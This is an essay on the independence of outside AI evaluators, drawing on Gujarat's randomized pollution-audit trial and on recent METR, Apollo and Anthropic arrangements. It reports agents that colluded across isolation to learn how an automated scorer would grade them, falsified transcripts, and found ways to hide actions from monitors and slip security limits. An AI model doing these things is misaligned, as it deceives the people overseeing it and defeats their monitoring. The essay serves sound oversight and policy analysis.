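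Who replies to a complaint matters most. If the Responsible Scaling Officer answers a complaint about his own decision, even a careful reply will look like self-defence. Someone outside that chain of decisions should write the reply. An employee who still disagrees should be able to send the exchange to an independent director herself, whereas under OpenAI's current policy Compliance decides whether to send it.

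## Independence of outside evaluators

A developer could ask an outsider to respond to a concern when its own executives are too close to the matter. The developer's managers can't fire an outside evaluator or cut her bonus, but the developer still decides whether she gets access, what she sees, and often what she may publish.

METR has removed one common source of dependence by refusing payment for its evaluations, although developers do give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford to refuse because of donors, whose commitments came to around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. However, METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under an NDA, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to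 approve the published results.

A developer can also punish an outsider more easily than an employee, because it only has to stop inviting her. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worried that their report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate serious incidents. They write that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any evaluator who needs to be invited back must feel some of this pressure, but few admit it.

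### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make outside assessors more honest comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many high-polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify an auditor for a false report.

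These rules didn't work. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

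1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and typically came ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

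Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Auditors under the old rules reported pollution an average of 0.30 standard deviations lower than the back-checks did. Auditors under the new rules reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those under the old rules, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The result held when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

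About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

The trial tested its changes as a package, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence, though, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The trial also gives better evidence about deliberate misreporting, which a back-check can expose, than about the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found in the laboratory.

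### What would work for AI

Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and someone independent of them could hire the evaluators. But METR's experience suggests this alone would achieve little, because a developer can still refuse access to an evaluator it doesn't pay.

Random assignment is harder in AI because there are few qualified evaluators and they specialise. A lottery might assign a biosecurity group to test software that monitors agents. The important point is that the developer shouldn't choose its own evaluator. An independent body could pick from the two or three groups competent in a subject and change the group every few years.

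A second team could back-check an evaluation by repeating some of the tests, if the developer kept the same version of the model and let the team use it. Two careful teams might still disagree, because red-teaming has no agreed instrument like the ones that measure sulphur dioxide. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore be risky until methods improve. Duflo and colleagues discuss an alternative, a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Someone could similarly train a known flaw into a test model and check which evaluators find it.

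The fall in pollution depended on enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and its inspections of the trial's plants between 2008 and 2011 led to 4,269 warnings and penalties. A truthful report on an AI model would probably have less effect, since no American regulator has comparable powers over frontier models.

### Two investigations at OpenAI

For the Hugging Face inquiry, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to spend two, but after they raised problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

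Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work. Agents had also disguised the commands they ran, falsifying parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI let the investigators publish these embarrassing findings.

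OpenAI limited the inquiry. It set the dates the investigators could study, and the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's plans to fix the problems. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argues that outsiders need to run the models and examine their training data to find out why agents misbehave. The Hugging Face inquiry was therefore better placed to establish what the agents did than why they did it.

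OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the inquiry's basic scope and terms. It allowed thirty of the more than one hundred direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also gave feedback on tone and emphasis. The investigators kept the useful right to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and they said it hadn't.

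The same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found one way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors and another that might let OpenAI's coding agents get around their security limits. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

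OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose redactions independently, so readers can't tell how much the missing material matters. The pilot was therefore more likely to improve OpenAI's safeguards than to inform anyone else about them.

### Anthropic's deal and OpenAI's new agreements

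In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as excluded from this access.

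Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. These terms address the main weakness of OpenAI's pilot. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because banks can't choose or dismiss their supervisors.

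Anthropic has created three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards, so SecureBio has an incentive to be agreeable during the review.

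The four agreements that OpenAI announced in November cover different work:

- **Apollo Research** will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The two plan a longer assessment in early 2027.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
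- **Goodfire** will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The work is useful, but thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

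The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Funding | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model and its raw reasoning, used remotely | No fee | OpenAI reviewed the text | Needed OpenAI's approval |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | No fee, about $400,000 in credits | Nearly any non-public information, but the authors could say whether anything important was missing | Full report, after OpenAI's review |
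| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | METR takes no fee | Evaluators couldn't disclose redactions independently | Summary only |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | METR takes no fee | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | No veto by Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Anthropic must approve the text | Needs Anthropic's approval |
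| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Not reported | Confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, which can explain the effect of redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and staff | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Financial ties other than a fee could also influence an evaluator. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Such a rule could miss other ties, such as those of Faculty, another Anthropic evaluator, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture and its many other commercial interests. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for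 more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, but an evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have far more at stake than a fee.

### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders can see. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, so a thief who broke into one small non-profit might learn the secrets of four competitors. In March, attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and others later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive, but better-funded attackers might. AI companies also worry that an evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a rival.

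These risks justify escorts and company-owned devices, which make leaks less likely without affecting the evaluator's conclusions. The risks also justify having a security expert read a report before publication. Approval by a communications team is harder to defend on security grounds, because that team specializes in the company's image.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture is the hardest case, because a design can be a valuable secret and also determine whether people can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's dismissed researchers had raised this issue of readability. Without seeing the design, an evaluator could test how well a finished model's written reasoning predicts what it does, but this couldn't warn anyone about a design the company was still planning. For a planned design, the company could let one or two evaluators read it on company premises and publish only their conclusion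 about whether people could monitor the model's reasoning.

### What staff may tell an evaluator

Outside evaluators learn much of what they need by talking to a developer's staff, who know which tests went badly and which logs to open. Anthropic and OpenAI limit these conversations in different ways.

Anthropic excludes some topics from what its staff can share with METR, but otherwise encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts mainly by person, using a list of pre-approved employees that assessors can ask to expand.

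Restricting which employees may talk freely to outside evaluators protects secrets that nobody thought to list, but it lets the company choose whom the evaluators hear from. An engineer whom OpenAI hadn't approved would have to identify herself to the company before telling Apollo much. Restricting topics instead avoids this problem, though it leaves each employee to judge borderline questions. A developer with a short, precise list of secrets should probably restrict topics.

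Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but asking OpenAI to confirm a fact that only three people know could expose the person who mentioned it. Apollo should look for documents first and ask OpenAI only if it finds none.

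Written rules of the kind that OpenAI's dismissed researchers requested should answer three questions.

Staff may share anything relevant to the assessment with outside evaluators, except for categories the company has listed in writing. The list should not cover the fact that a safeguard failed or that a manager cancelled a test.

Evaluators and the company should communicate through a company-provided messaging system that keeps records, so that neither side has to rely on memory in a dispute. Product managers should not be able to read the messages. Staff should also be able to talk to evaluators in private, as METR proposed in October.

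In cases of doubt, a named person outside the team that wants to release the model should decide and reply in writing within one working day. The company should not discipline an employee for following that reply, even if it later decides the reply was wrong.

Suppose METR asks an engineer why a monitor missed an agent's attack. She can say immediately that the monitor was off for six hours and who approved turning it off. If the full explanation involves an unreleased design, she asks the named person before saying more. If he refuses, METR can report that it didn't get a complete answer.

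### California's laws on evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment. According to Lau and colleagues, SB 813 sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 sets up one for registering AI auditors. Certification could help buyers and courts identify competent evaluators, and a register could make it easier to trace who had approved a bad system.

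Gujarat is a reason not to expect much from either alone, since its auditors were already certified when they filed their false readings. The protection California's frameworks give to independence will depend on their rules about conflicts of interest. To address the problems in Gujarat, those rules would have to cover who chooses the evaluator, who owns its shares, who sets its fee, and whether it could get other work from the same developer.

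Protecting an evaluator's staff against retaliation takes more than a ban on firing them, because the developer, which isn't their employer, can retaliate by cancelling their passes or choosing another evaluator next year. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects staff who report a violation of law from retaliation by their own employer, but ordinary employment law gives them little help against the developer. If a developer ends an assessment early, or declines to renew one after a critical report, a state could require it to explain why in writing and let the evaluator publish a reply.
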